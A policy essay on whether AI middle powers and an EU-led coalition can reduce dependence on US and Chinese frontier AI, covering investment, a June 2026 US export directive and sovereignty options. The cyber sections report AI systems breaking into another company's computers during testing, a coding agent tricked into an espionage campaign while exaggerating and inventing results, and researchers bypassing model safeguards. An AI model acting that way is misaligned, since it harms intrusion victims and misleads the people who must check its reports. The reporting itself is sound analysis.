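# Middle powers' dependence on foreign frontier AI and the prospects of an EU-led coalition

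## Which states are AI middle powers, and who builds frontier AI

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models. Other wealthy or regionally important states, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the members of the European Union, use those models and bear their risks, but do not decide how they are trained or who may have access. Policy writers call these states "AI middle powers". Some want the middle powers to act together, and the EU is an obvious candidate to lead because it has the largest market among them and the most developed AI law. Whether the EU could lead such a coalition, and what the coalition could achieve, depends on which states belong to it and how far they are behind the American and Chinese companies in building AI models.

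### The models and what goes into them

The term "general-purpose AI" (GPAI) entered regulation through the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers models "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". A model that drafts contracts, writes software and translates Finnish qualifies, unlike one that only reads X-rays. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, so not every general-purpose model is a frontier model. Frontier developers are the companies that train frontier models, and producer states are the states where those companies have their headquarters, in practice the US and China.

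Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, its parameters or "weights", until it predicts its training data well. Developers do the arithmetic on thousands of specialised chips wired together in one data centre. This computing power is called "compute", and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of operations it took. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest system known in March 2025. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. At its full theoretical speed, Colossus could do 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in just under six days, though real training runs never reach full speed. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

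A developer can publish a model's weights or keep them and offer access through an interface (an API). Anyone with enough chips can copy and run a published, or "open-weight", model, and the developer cannot take it back. With an API, customers send their requests to the developer's machines, and the developer can cut them off. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 notable models in the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

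### What "middle power" means

Scholars of international relations have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on what it means. Some rank states by material and military strength, while others look at regional influence, conduct in multilateral bodies, or how a country's diplomats describe it. The choice of criteria considerably changes which states qualify. For example, *The Great Fragmentation* (2026), Vision of Humanity's study of shifts in world power, classes India and European states as great powers, which would exclude several of the most important candidates for an AI coalition.

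Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, gave the term its narrower AI sense. His *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers* defined the group as "most advanced economies that are not the US or China". In context "most" means "nearly all", and his examples include Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues quote only the words "most advanced economies", which sounds like a smaller group. In July 2025, Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* added the condition that the economy should have some path to a niche or leverage in a world that the two AI powers dominate. As a shorthand he offered the G20 without the US and China, which is convenient but rough, since it includes Russia and excludes Singapore, Israel and Taiwan.

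Schwab and colleagues define AI middle powers by position instead of wealth. They use the term for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer, and so cannot regulate models at the point of creation, but whose market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. Their test for the first condition uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, a transparency law for AI companies that defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A jurisdiction meets the condition if, as of 30 July 2026 and according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above that threshold.

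They prefer to define middle powers by position mainly because wealth picks out the wrong states for anyone interested in AI rules. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample of twenty jurisdictions, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Leicht's shorthand would include Brazil, which is in the G20, even if "advanced economy" does not. Position also captures what these otherwise very different states share, since each must govern models that foreign companies built elsewhere. Leicht has moved toward defining middle powers this way. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which he wrote with Dean W. Ball, describes them as nations with institutional and industrial capacity "but without frontier AI development capability".

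Chatham House, a London think tank, uses "middle powers" to mean countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still aim to influence its development and governance. This definition seems less useful here because it depends partly on ambition. A government could join or leave the category by changing its mind, and the question in dispute is whether middle powers will try to exert influence together.

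The definition by position is the best of these for thinking about a coalition, but both its lower and upper boundaries are problematic. It sets no minimum for how much market or influence a state needs. Schwab and colleagues scored their jurisdictions on six equally weighted clusters of indicators, including economic weight, defence, compute and diplomatic agility. The scores range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France with no gap wider than 0.55, so there is no natural break between middle and small powers. The upper boundary is fixed at 10^26 operations, although the frontier moves. If training compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, a developer could cross that line while falling further behind the leaders. Its home state would then no longer count as a middle power, even though it had no more control over frontier AI than before.

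### France, Canada, the UK and the EU

That could happen soonest in France. Its national champion, Mistral, is a Paris company that trains its own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues treat France as a boundary case because Mistral's models fell below the line in July. In October Mistral previewed a much bigger model, Large 4, with a trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, two months is about five million seconds, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of the theoretical speed. A rough estimate is therefore 2 × 10^25 operations, or double that if Mistral trained at 8-bit precision. Either way, Large 4 is under California's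 line but above the 10^25 operations at which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".

Compute is only a proxy for capability, and a skilled developer can get more capability from less compute. Mistral describes Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models and well ahead of any other open-weight model from the US or Europe. But this comparison is mostly with open models, and the most capable American models are closed, so France still belongs among the middle powers. A training run three to five times larger would change France's formal classification but little else.

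Canada is a similar but simpler case. Its best-known developer, Cohere, trains and releases general-purpose models, but their estimated compute is also below the frontier threshold.

The UK is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Read literally, "no developer headquartered there" might exclude the UK, yet Schwab and colleagues include it. Its inclusion makes sense only if the developer is Google, a Californian company. Stanford HAI also attributes DeepMind's work to Google when it counts models by organisation. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where the activity happens. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production on Swiss soil accounts for only one, while Vietnam has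 one position through its firms and four on its territory. They stress that neither link is enough to establish that a government has control. The UK has the activity without the parent company. British law reaches DeepMind's offices and staff, an advantage Japan and India lack, but an American owner under American jurisdiction ultimately decides what to train, release and sell. On balance, the UK is a middle power, though an unusually well-placed one.

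The EU is not a state, so it fits awkwardly under a definition that refers to economies or countries. A definition based on position suits it better, because the test is whether a jurisdiction makes rules and has a market behind them. Schwab and colleagues map EU instruments as their twentieth jurisdiction, with separate entries for France and Germany, although the binding AI rules that apply to general-purpose models in those two countries are the EU's. The EU is also an awkward case because middle powers are supposed to be unable to regulate at the point of model creation, yet it is the only jurisdiction in the sample that imposes a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. It does this from outside, by setting conditions for selling into its market. Whether or not this works in practice, it makes the EU different in kind from the states it might lead.

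### How concentrated AI development is

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI companies in the US in 2025, about 83% of the world total, and a reported $12.4 billion into those in China, according to Stanford HAI. The Chinese figure understates the country's total investment because it excludes state money. Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for strategic as well as financial ends, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, so the gap with the US would still be wide even if recent state spending were much higher than the average.

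The middle powers attracted even less. The UK attracted $5.9 billion, France $4.4 billion, Canada $4.3 billion, India $4.1 billion, South Korea $1.8 billion and Japan $1.1 billion. If Stanford HAI's total of $20.9 billion for Europe includes the UK, then Europe, Canada, India, South Korea and Japan together attracted about $32 billion, a ninth of the American sum.

Compute is similarly concentrated. In October 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute had ended up in the US since 2022, with about 10% in China, including chips made there, and about 18% in all other countries combined. These estimates are based on customs and production records and show where the chips went, rather than who owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from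 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls, which may amount to a third of all the compute in China.

For a middle power, the difference between where compute is located and who owns it matters a good deal. Google plans to spend $6.4 billion on cloud infrastructure in Germany between 2026 and 2029. The spending will raise Germany's share of world compute when counted by location and Google's share when counted by owner.

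The gap is also growing in absolute terms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the same five American companies' expected capital spending at more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a funding round of €3 billion, which is large for a European start-up but equal to about two days of the five companies' expected spending.

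The states most likely to matter to an EU-led coalition have quite different AI capabilities. The United Kingdom has the most private AI investment of the five outside the EU and hosts DeepMind's laboratories, but it has no British-owned frontier developer. Canada has Cohere, and Stanford HAI counted one notable Canadian model in 2025. Japan has little private investment but is backing Noetra, a venture with 44 investors that plans to train models for robotics and industry on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea comes closest to being a third producer of models after the United States and China. Stanford HAI counted five notable South Korean models in 2025 and the country's science ministry counted eight, though Brookings judges that they do not match the best American and Chinese systems. India draws nearly as much private investment as Canada but has no models in Stanford HAI's 2025 count.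 It relies heavily on foreign money for infrastructure, including a $17.5 billion pledge from Microsoft. The EU has Mistral and, since 30 July 2026, an open tender for up to seven large AI data centres, or "gigafactories". Brussels and the member states will contribute at most €10 billion to these and hope to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

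## Dependence on foreign AI and exposure to its risks

Middle powers have two separate problems with foreign AI. Dependence means that users in the country, such as hospitals or ministries, rely on a model that a foreign company or government can withdraw. Exposure means that a model can harm people in the country whether or not anyone there uses it. If Canada banned every American model, it would no longer depend on them, but criminals abroad could still use them to hack Canadian hospitals.

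Reducing dependence and reducing exposure require different policies, and sometimes opposite ones. A good substitute for foreign AI would end a country's dependence but would not reduce its exposure. Tighter American control over the most dangerous models might reduce exposure, because fewer attackers would have them, but it would also make access less secure for everyone outside the United States.

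### Sensitivity, vulnerability and weaponized interdependence

The harm that dependence does to a country depends on what the country can do after it loses access. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how quickly and badly a change abroad hurts a country before it adjusts its policies, and vulnerability is how badly the change still hurts afterwards. If two countries each import 35% of their oil, a price rise hits both equally at first, so they are equally sensitive. But if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

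The same reasoning applies to AI. A law firm that suddenly loses access to its model is sensitive if its staff cannot finish a filing on time, but not very vulnerable if within days they have moved to another model that does the work almost as well. Vulnerability therefore depends mostly on how good the next-best model is and how long it takes to switch. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. When this premium is small, losing access to the best systems is mostly an inconvenience.

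Keohane and Nye's terms describe the country that loses access. In a 2019 article, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman asked why some states can impose such losses on others. They argued that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to coerce others. They called this "weaponized interdependence". The state can cut an adversary off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were financial messaging and the internet. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where the hubs are a handful of products and the cloud services that run them.

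Most of the debate about AI concerns the chokepoint effect, but governments also have reason to worry about monitoring. When Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched its Fable 5 model, it required customers' data to be retained for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) points out that a US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. A ministry that sends source code or draft legislation to an American model therefore has to assume that American officials could obtain it, although neither fact shows that they read foreign customers' requests.

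### The June 2026 directive

The clearest case of a government cutting off access to AI followed an expansion of that access. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to find flaws in software. The organisations used it to scan their own code and fix flaws before attackers found them, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relied on a Financial Times report. At about the same time, the EU negotiated access for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

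On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, at 5:21pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. "Foreign person" covered everyone without American nationality, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

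Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but no earlier letter was nearly as broad as this one.

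He cited two legal provisions, both described in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

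Both provisions had to be read very broadly to cover Anthropic's customers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it did not yet have that power. Nobody had previously used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. One customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down. On 18 June, members of Congress wrote to the department asking for the directive's factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

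The government's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Reuters' account of the letter in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The concern stemmed from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position within two days.

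A bypass that works for a user in Seoul also works for one in Ohio, so the Amazon report alone does not explain why the order singled out foreigners. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence explains more, but not why the order covered Japan and Canada. Most likely, the government used export law because that was the tool it had. Congress had created no licence for releasing AI models, and Just Security suggested that without broader safety rules the department might have no option but one-off private directives. If so, excluding allies was a side effect. That is mildly reassuring about American intentions, but less so about the protection an alliance offers, because the order treated British hospitals and Russian spy agencies alike as foreign.

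### How access came back

Washington relaxed the controls in stages, starting with US organisations. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" on an attached list to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

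On the same day, OpenAI announced that only a small group of trusted partners would initially get its new GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limit to a US government request and adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg. OpenAI received no public order like Anthropic's, but Winter-Levy writes that the administration "appeared to strong-arm" the company. An informal request probably carried considerable weight after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

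The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after nearly three weeks' absence. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to international partners. The US government later removed the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as well.

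Anthropic also promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It said it would report significant new ways to bypass its safeguards, share its intelligence on misuse before publication, and set aside staff and compute for joint research. Other governments got no equivalent promises. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everybody else, which suggests that technical cooperation with a developer does not protect a country from the decisions of the developer's government.

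### What the allies wanted

Leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Evian, France, the week after the directive. Representatives of several members proposed to Lutnick a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the European Commission accepted that powerful models could justify restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, challenged reporters to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

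These governments were asking to be included in the American system, but others concluded that they should rely on it less. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. According to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the episode as a question of national AI capability, while the former security minister Tom Tugendhat blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building a competitive industry.

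A government can seek a place on Washington's list and develop alternatives to American suppliers at the same time, at least for a while, and the EU was doing both. When the directive arrived, the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for securing the supply of chips and critical minerals. But the two aims compete for money and goodwill. A government that expects a place on the list has less reason to pay for alternatives, and replacing American suppliers may make a place harder to get.

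Woodward and Rogoyski say the search for alternatives fits Farrell and Newman's theory, which predicts that coercion drives its victims to look for a way out. Their precedent is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison explains the motive well but understates how hard it would be to leave. Navigation satellites stay useful for many years, whereas a frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months, so a state that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to keep rebuilding it.

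### Cyberattacks and accidents

Better access to American models would do little to help a country targeted by an AI-run attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how a group that the company attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators tricked Claude's coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step programming tasks with little supervision, into treating the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few points.

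The campaign was less impressive than that percentage suggests. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, most of the tools were ordinary open-source ones, and the operators had to check the model's work because the model exaggerated results and sometimes invented them. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that the evidence comes from one company's account of the misuse of its own product, and that no one has independently confirmed how successful the attacks were. Still, the case illustrates the exposure problem, since an American company made the model, a Chinese group used it, and the victims did not need to be the company's customers.

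Government tests show the trend more clearly. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on how well public models could attack a realistic simulation of a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor at the start of that period, and a full attempt cost about £65. No model finished the whole attack, and the NCSC added that the models' activity tended to be fairly easy to detect.

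The finding that no model could finish was soon out of date. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart published results from a 32-step exercise on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models completed it six or seven times in ten, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it once in ten attempts. The testers had turned off system-level safeguards on the closed models, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's single success may be the more worrying result for exposure, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

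Middle powers are exposed to accidents as well as attacks. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their AI systems had broken into another company's computers. OpenAI's system did so during a test with reduced safeguards, in an environment that the company wrongly believed it had sealed off. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably object that press reports of models "going rogue" draw attention away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Rules about which models may go on sale would not have prevented this accident, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. A middle power has no say in how a Californian company isolates its tests, but the computers that an agent reaches could be in any country.

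### Economic harm without the profits

Economic exposure is harder to measure, but cyberattacks are already a macroeconomic risk. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the International Monetary Fund's finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024. In 2022, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. The supply of skilled hackers has limited the number of such attacks, and AI weakens that limit.

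A country could also lose jobs to foreign AI and receive only part of the gains. Suppose a German insurer uses an American model to replace half of its claims handlers. The insurer saves money and Germany taxes its higher profits, but the German budget pays the unemployment benefits, and the developer earns most of its profit and pays most of its tax elsewhere. If German insurers avoid the model and lose customers to foreign rivals that use it, Germany still loses jobs, without the savings. The example is hypothetical, and nobody yet knows how large the effect will be, but it shows why refusing to use foreign AI does not protect a country from economic disruption.

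The US would face disruption too, but it could tax the AI developers based there to pay for retraining or benefits. A middle power can tax sales on its territory, and its pension funds can buy the developers' shares, but neither gives it a claim on most of the profits.

### Why middle powers have few remedies

To deal with harmful products, a government can usually require a licence before sale, inspect the manufacturer's premises, order a recall, impose fines, let victims sue, or tax the company and spend the money on repairing the damage. The US could do any of these to Anthropic or OpenAI if Congress passed the necessary laws. A middle power can apply them mainly to what the companies sell or do on its territory.

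That kind of power is little use to a dependent government, which gains nothing by threatening to ban a model it has just lost access to. Contracts do not help much either. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy in June, because the supplier's government had ordered it to stop and the supplier could not put that right. The order could be challenged only in American courts under American law. Foreign governments complained, but Commerce had published no criteria that they could accuse it of misapplying.

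Market rules are somewhat more useful against exposure, because a developer that wants European customers may accept safety conditions for its whole product. They do not reach a developer that does not want to sell in Europe, or an attacker who rents a model in a third country. Fines are also hard to collect from a company with few local assets.

The two problems also make it harder for middle powers to decide what to ask of Washington, because they want the US to be stricter about dangerous capabilities but also to give them more access. Trusted-partner schemes try to do both, but someone has to decide which partners to trust, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary made that decision.

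### Military dependence

Armed forces face the same risks as civilian users, and some additional ones. An army that loses a model in the middle of an operation may not be able to work more slowly for a week, as a company usually can. An ally is also most likely to lose access when Washington disapproves of its actions, which may be when it needs the system most. Because armed forces keep many of their uses of AI secret, they cannot easily get outside help to check whether a supplier has changed a model.

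The conflict between the US and Iran that began in February 2026 provides the best recent evidence. Gupta calls it the first in which the American military has used frontier AI on such a scale. During the conflict, the satellite company Planet Labs indefinitely stopped publishing images of Iran and the surrounding region at the White House's request, and said it would release them only case by case. Anyone who relied on those images, including governments that were not at war, lost an independent view of the conflict.

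The conflict also made data centres targets. Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that served many kinds of customers. Gupta describes the attacks as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March Iran named 18 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as legitimate military targets. In May the Pentagon announced agreements to put frontier AI on its classified networks with seven companies, several of which were on Iran's list. A middle power that runs military systems on the same companies' infrastructure could therefore lose those systems because of a war it is not involved in.

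Before the June directive, Gupta had already drawn a lesson from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in one of two cases. Gupta's lesson is that a foreign defence ministry in a dispute over the same technology would have no comparable standing. Gupta also describes a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier, under pressure from its government, slows a service or quietly makes it less accurate while denying that anything has changed.

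These cases support the general worry better than they support specific claims about AI models. Planet Labs withheld images, and the Iranian drones hit buildings. Gupta gives no example of an allied military losing an AI model during combat, or of anyone using a soft kill switch. Her suggestion that a delay of 200 milliseconds could ruin a precision strike is not very convincing for remote language models, which commonly take longer than that to answer. Quietly reduced accuracy in intelligence analysis or target selection seems a more realistic danger, because officers might not notice it for weeks.

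American allies have depended on the United States militarily for decades. Many fly American aircraft and rely on American satellites, and they have judged the alliance to be worth the risk. AI increases that dependence because access to a model that runs on American servers can be cut off the same day relations with Washington turn bad. A fighter jet already in Japan would remain usable, at least until it needed spare parts or software.

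### How dangerous dependence is now

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that governments should worry about basic security instead. Most intruders do not need frontier AI, because they get in through unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The AI-run campaign of 2025 relied on similar weaknesses. When the British government wrote to business leaders about AI threats in 2026, it told them that AISI had found frontier capabilities doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. It then recommended the same precautions as for traditional attacks, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. Woodward and Rogoyski, who take dependence very seriously, agree that for a country short of money, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today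 than a pound spent on training models.

Evidence from Project Glasswing also gives the sceptic some support. By June its members had found so many flaws that Anthropic said the bottleneck was checking, reporting and patching them. An agency that already knows of more flaws than it can fix would gain little from a model that is better at finding them, although one that also writes patches could help. Middle powers also benefit when others have access to Mythos. If an American company uses it to repair a widely used operating system, the update protects computers in France and Japan too.

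This works less well for software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system or the controls of a regional power grid. US AI companies are unlikely to scan that code, so the country's own defenders need a good model. British officials already use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the June withdrawal. The advice to concentrate on basic security also becomes harder to follow as models improve, because attackers can search for neglected systems faster and more cheaply, which leaves less time to patch them.

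The other sceptical argument is that access came back. For most users of Fable 5, the June episode tested sensitivity, not vulnerability. They lost a tool without notice, and some businesses were interrupted mid-task, but they could still use Anthropic's older models, competitors' models and several open-weight models. After a few days of adjustment, the remaining disruption was probably modest for most of them. Relations between European and American cyber agencies also held up because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

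But the restoration of access is weak evidence about what would happen next time. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, and the government asked OpenAI to limit its own model while it was still dealing with Anthropic's. An executive order of 2 June also gave Washington a standing but voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. However, American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to lobby against another cut-off. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse an instrument once someone has shown that it works. That seems right for models with serious offensive capabilities but much less certain for ordinary commercial ones.

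On this evidence, dependence is not yet dangerous for most civilian uses, but it already harms security in cyber defence and some military uses. How fast that changes depends largely on the frontier premium. If the best closed models move well ahead of the alternatives, a cut-off like the one in June would do far more damage, and Washington would have stronger security reasons to order one. Governments would have little time to respond, since Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours and a large data centre takes years to build.

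## What AI sovereignty can mean for a single state

Governments that fear losing access to foreign AI often promise "AI sovereignty", the ability to obtain, run and govern the AI a country relies on without another state's permission. Many people use the phrase more loosely. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes sovereign AI strategies as ones that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, a description that could fit almost any AI policy.

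No middle power can be sovereign over all of AI. The Austrian institute oiip argues that no state other than the US and China could secure independent access to every layer of the technology, however much it spent. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that even those two are not fully sovereign, because they need advanced chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. A single state can still control some layers, and its protection depends on which ones it controls.

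### Which layers a middle power can control

| Layer | What a middle power can realistically control | What usually stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power plants, grid connections, planning permission | Some fuel and equipment |
| Chips | Certain materials, tools or components, in a few countries | Design and manufacture of the leading AI chips |
| Data centres | Location, security and, with enough money, ownership | The chips inside and often the operator |
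| Models | Adapted open-weight models and specialised national ones | The most capable models |
| Data | Public records and the rules for health and industrial data | Data that users send to foreign services |
| Deployment | Which tasks use AI, and what replaces a lost supplier | The terms of access to closed models |
| Evaluation | A national testing institute | Access to unreleased models |
| Law | Rules for sale and use at home | Producer states' rules on training and export |

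Middle powers look strongest in energy. The power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, and according to Chatham House, energy could plausibly be the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the US. Sweden, Finland and Canada have cool climates that reduce the energy data centres need, while the Gulf states have cheap fuel. Most of Europe is worse placed because its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. But cheap power may only attract foreign companies. If an American company runs a data centre in Sweden, Sweden gets some jobs and tax, but the US government can still order the company to stop serving Swedish customers.

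Owning the data centre gives a state more control, although the chips still come from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of sovereign AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. According to the index, national data centres mostly shift a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. That is right, but the shift still makes a country less vulnerable to a sudden cutoff. An export ban on chips prevents it from expanding, but the chips it already owns keep working as long as it can maintain them. An order restricting access to a foreign model, by contrast, can take effect within hours.

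Data, deployment, evaluation and law cost much less to control. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a serious evaluation and training programme at tens of millions of dollars a year, and of adapting an open-weight model to a national language at less than $10 million. Machines to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. A state that wants protection from a sudden cut-off mainly needs a decent model on machines it controls, because good laws and testers would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026.

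### Training a frontier model and running one

To train a frontier model, a developer needs tens of thousands of chips working together for months, and people who know how to use them. To keep up, it then has to train again on a larger scale. Running a finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, takes far less. The operator loads the weights onto a small group of chips and adds more as the number of users grows.

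In the UK, for example, the best public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, or 125 to 175 megawatts. The leading American laboratories are now building one-gigawatt campuses, each of which would draw 200 times as much as Isambard-AI. The estimates rest on a blog post and a consultancy's figures, so the 25-to-35 ratio is rough. It is also too low for the largest systems, since xAI's Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025, 60 times as much as Isambard-AI.

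The gap can also be measured in training time. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a training run achieved 40% of that speed, the whole machine would need about a year and a half to do 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, and nobody else could use it during that time. If the compute behind leading models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would be eight to eleven times greater by the end of the run.

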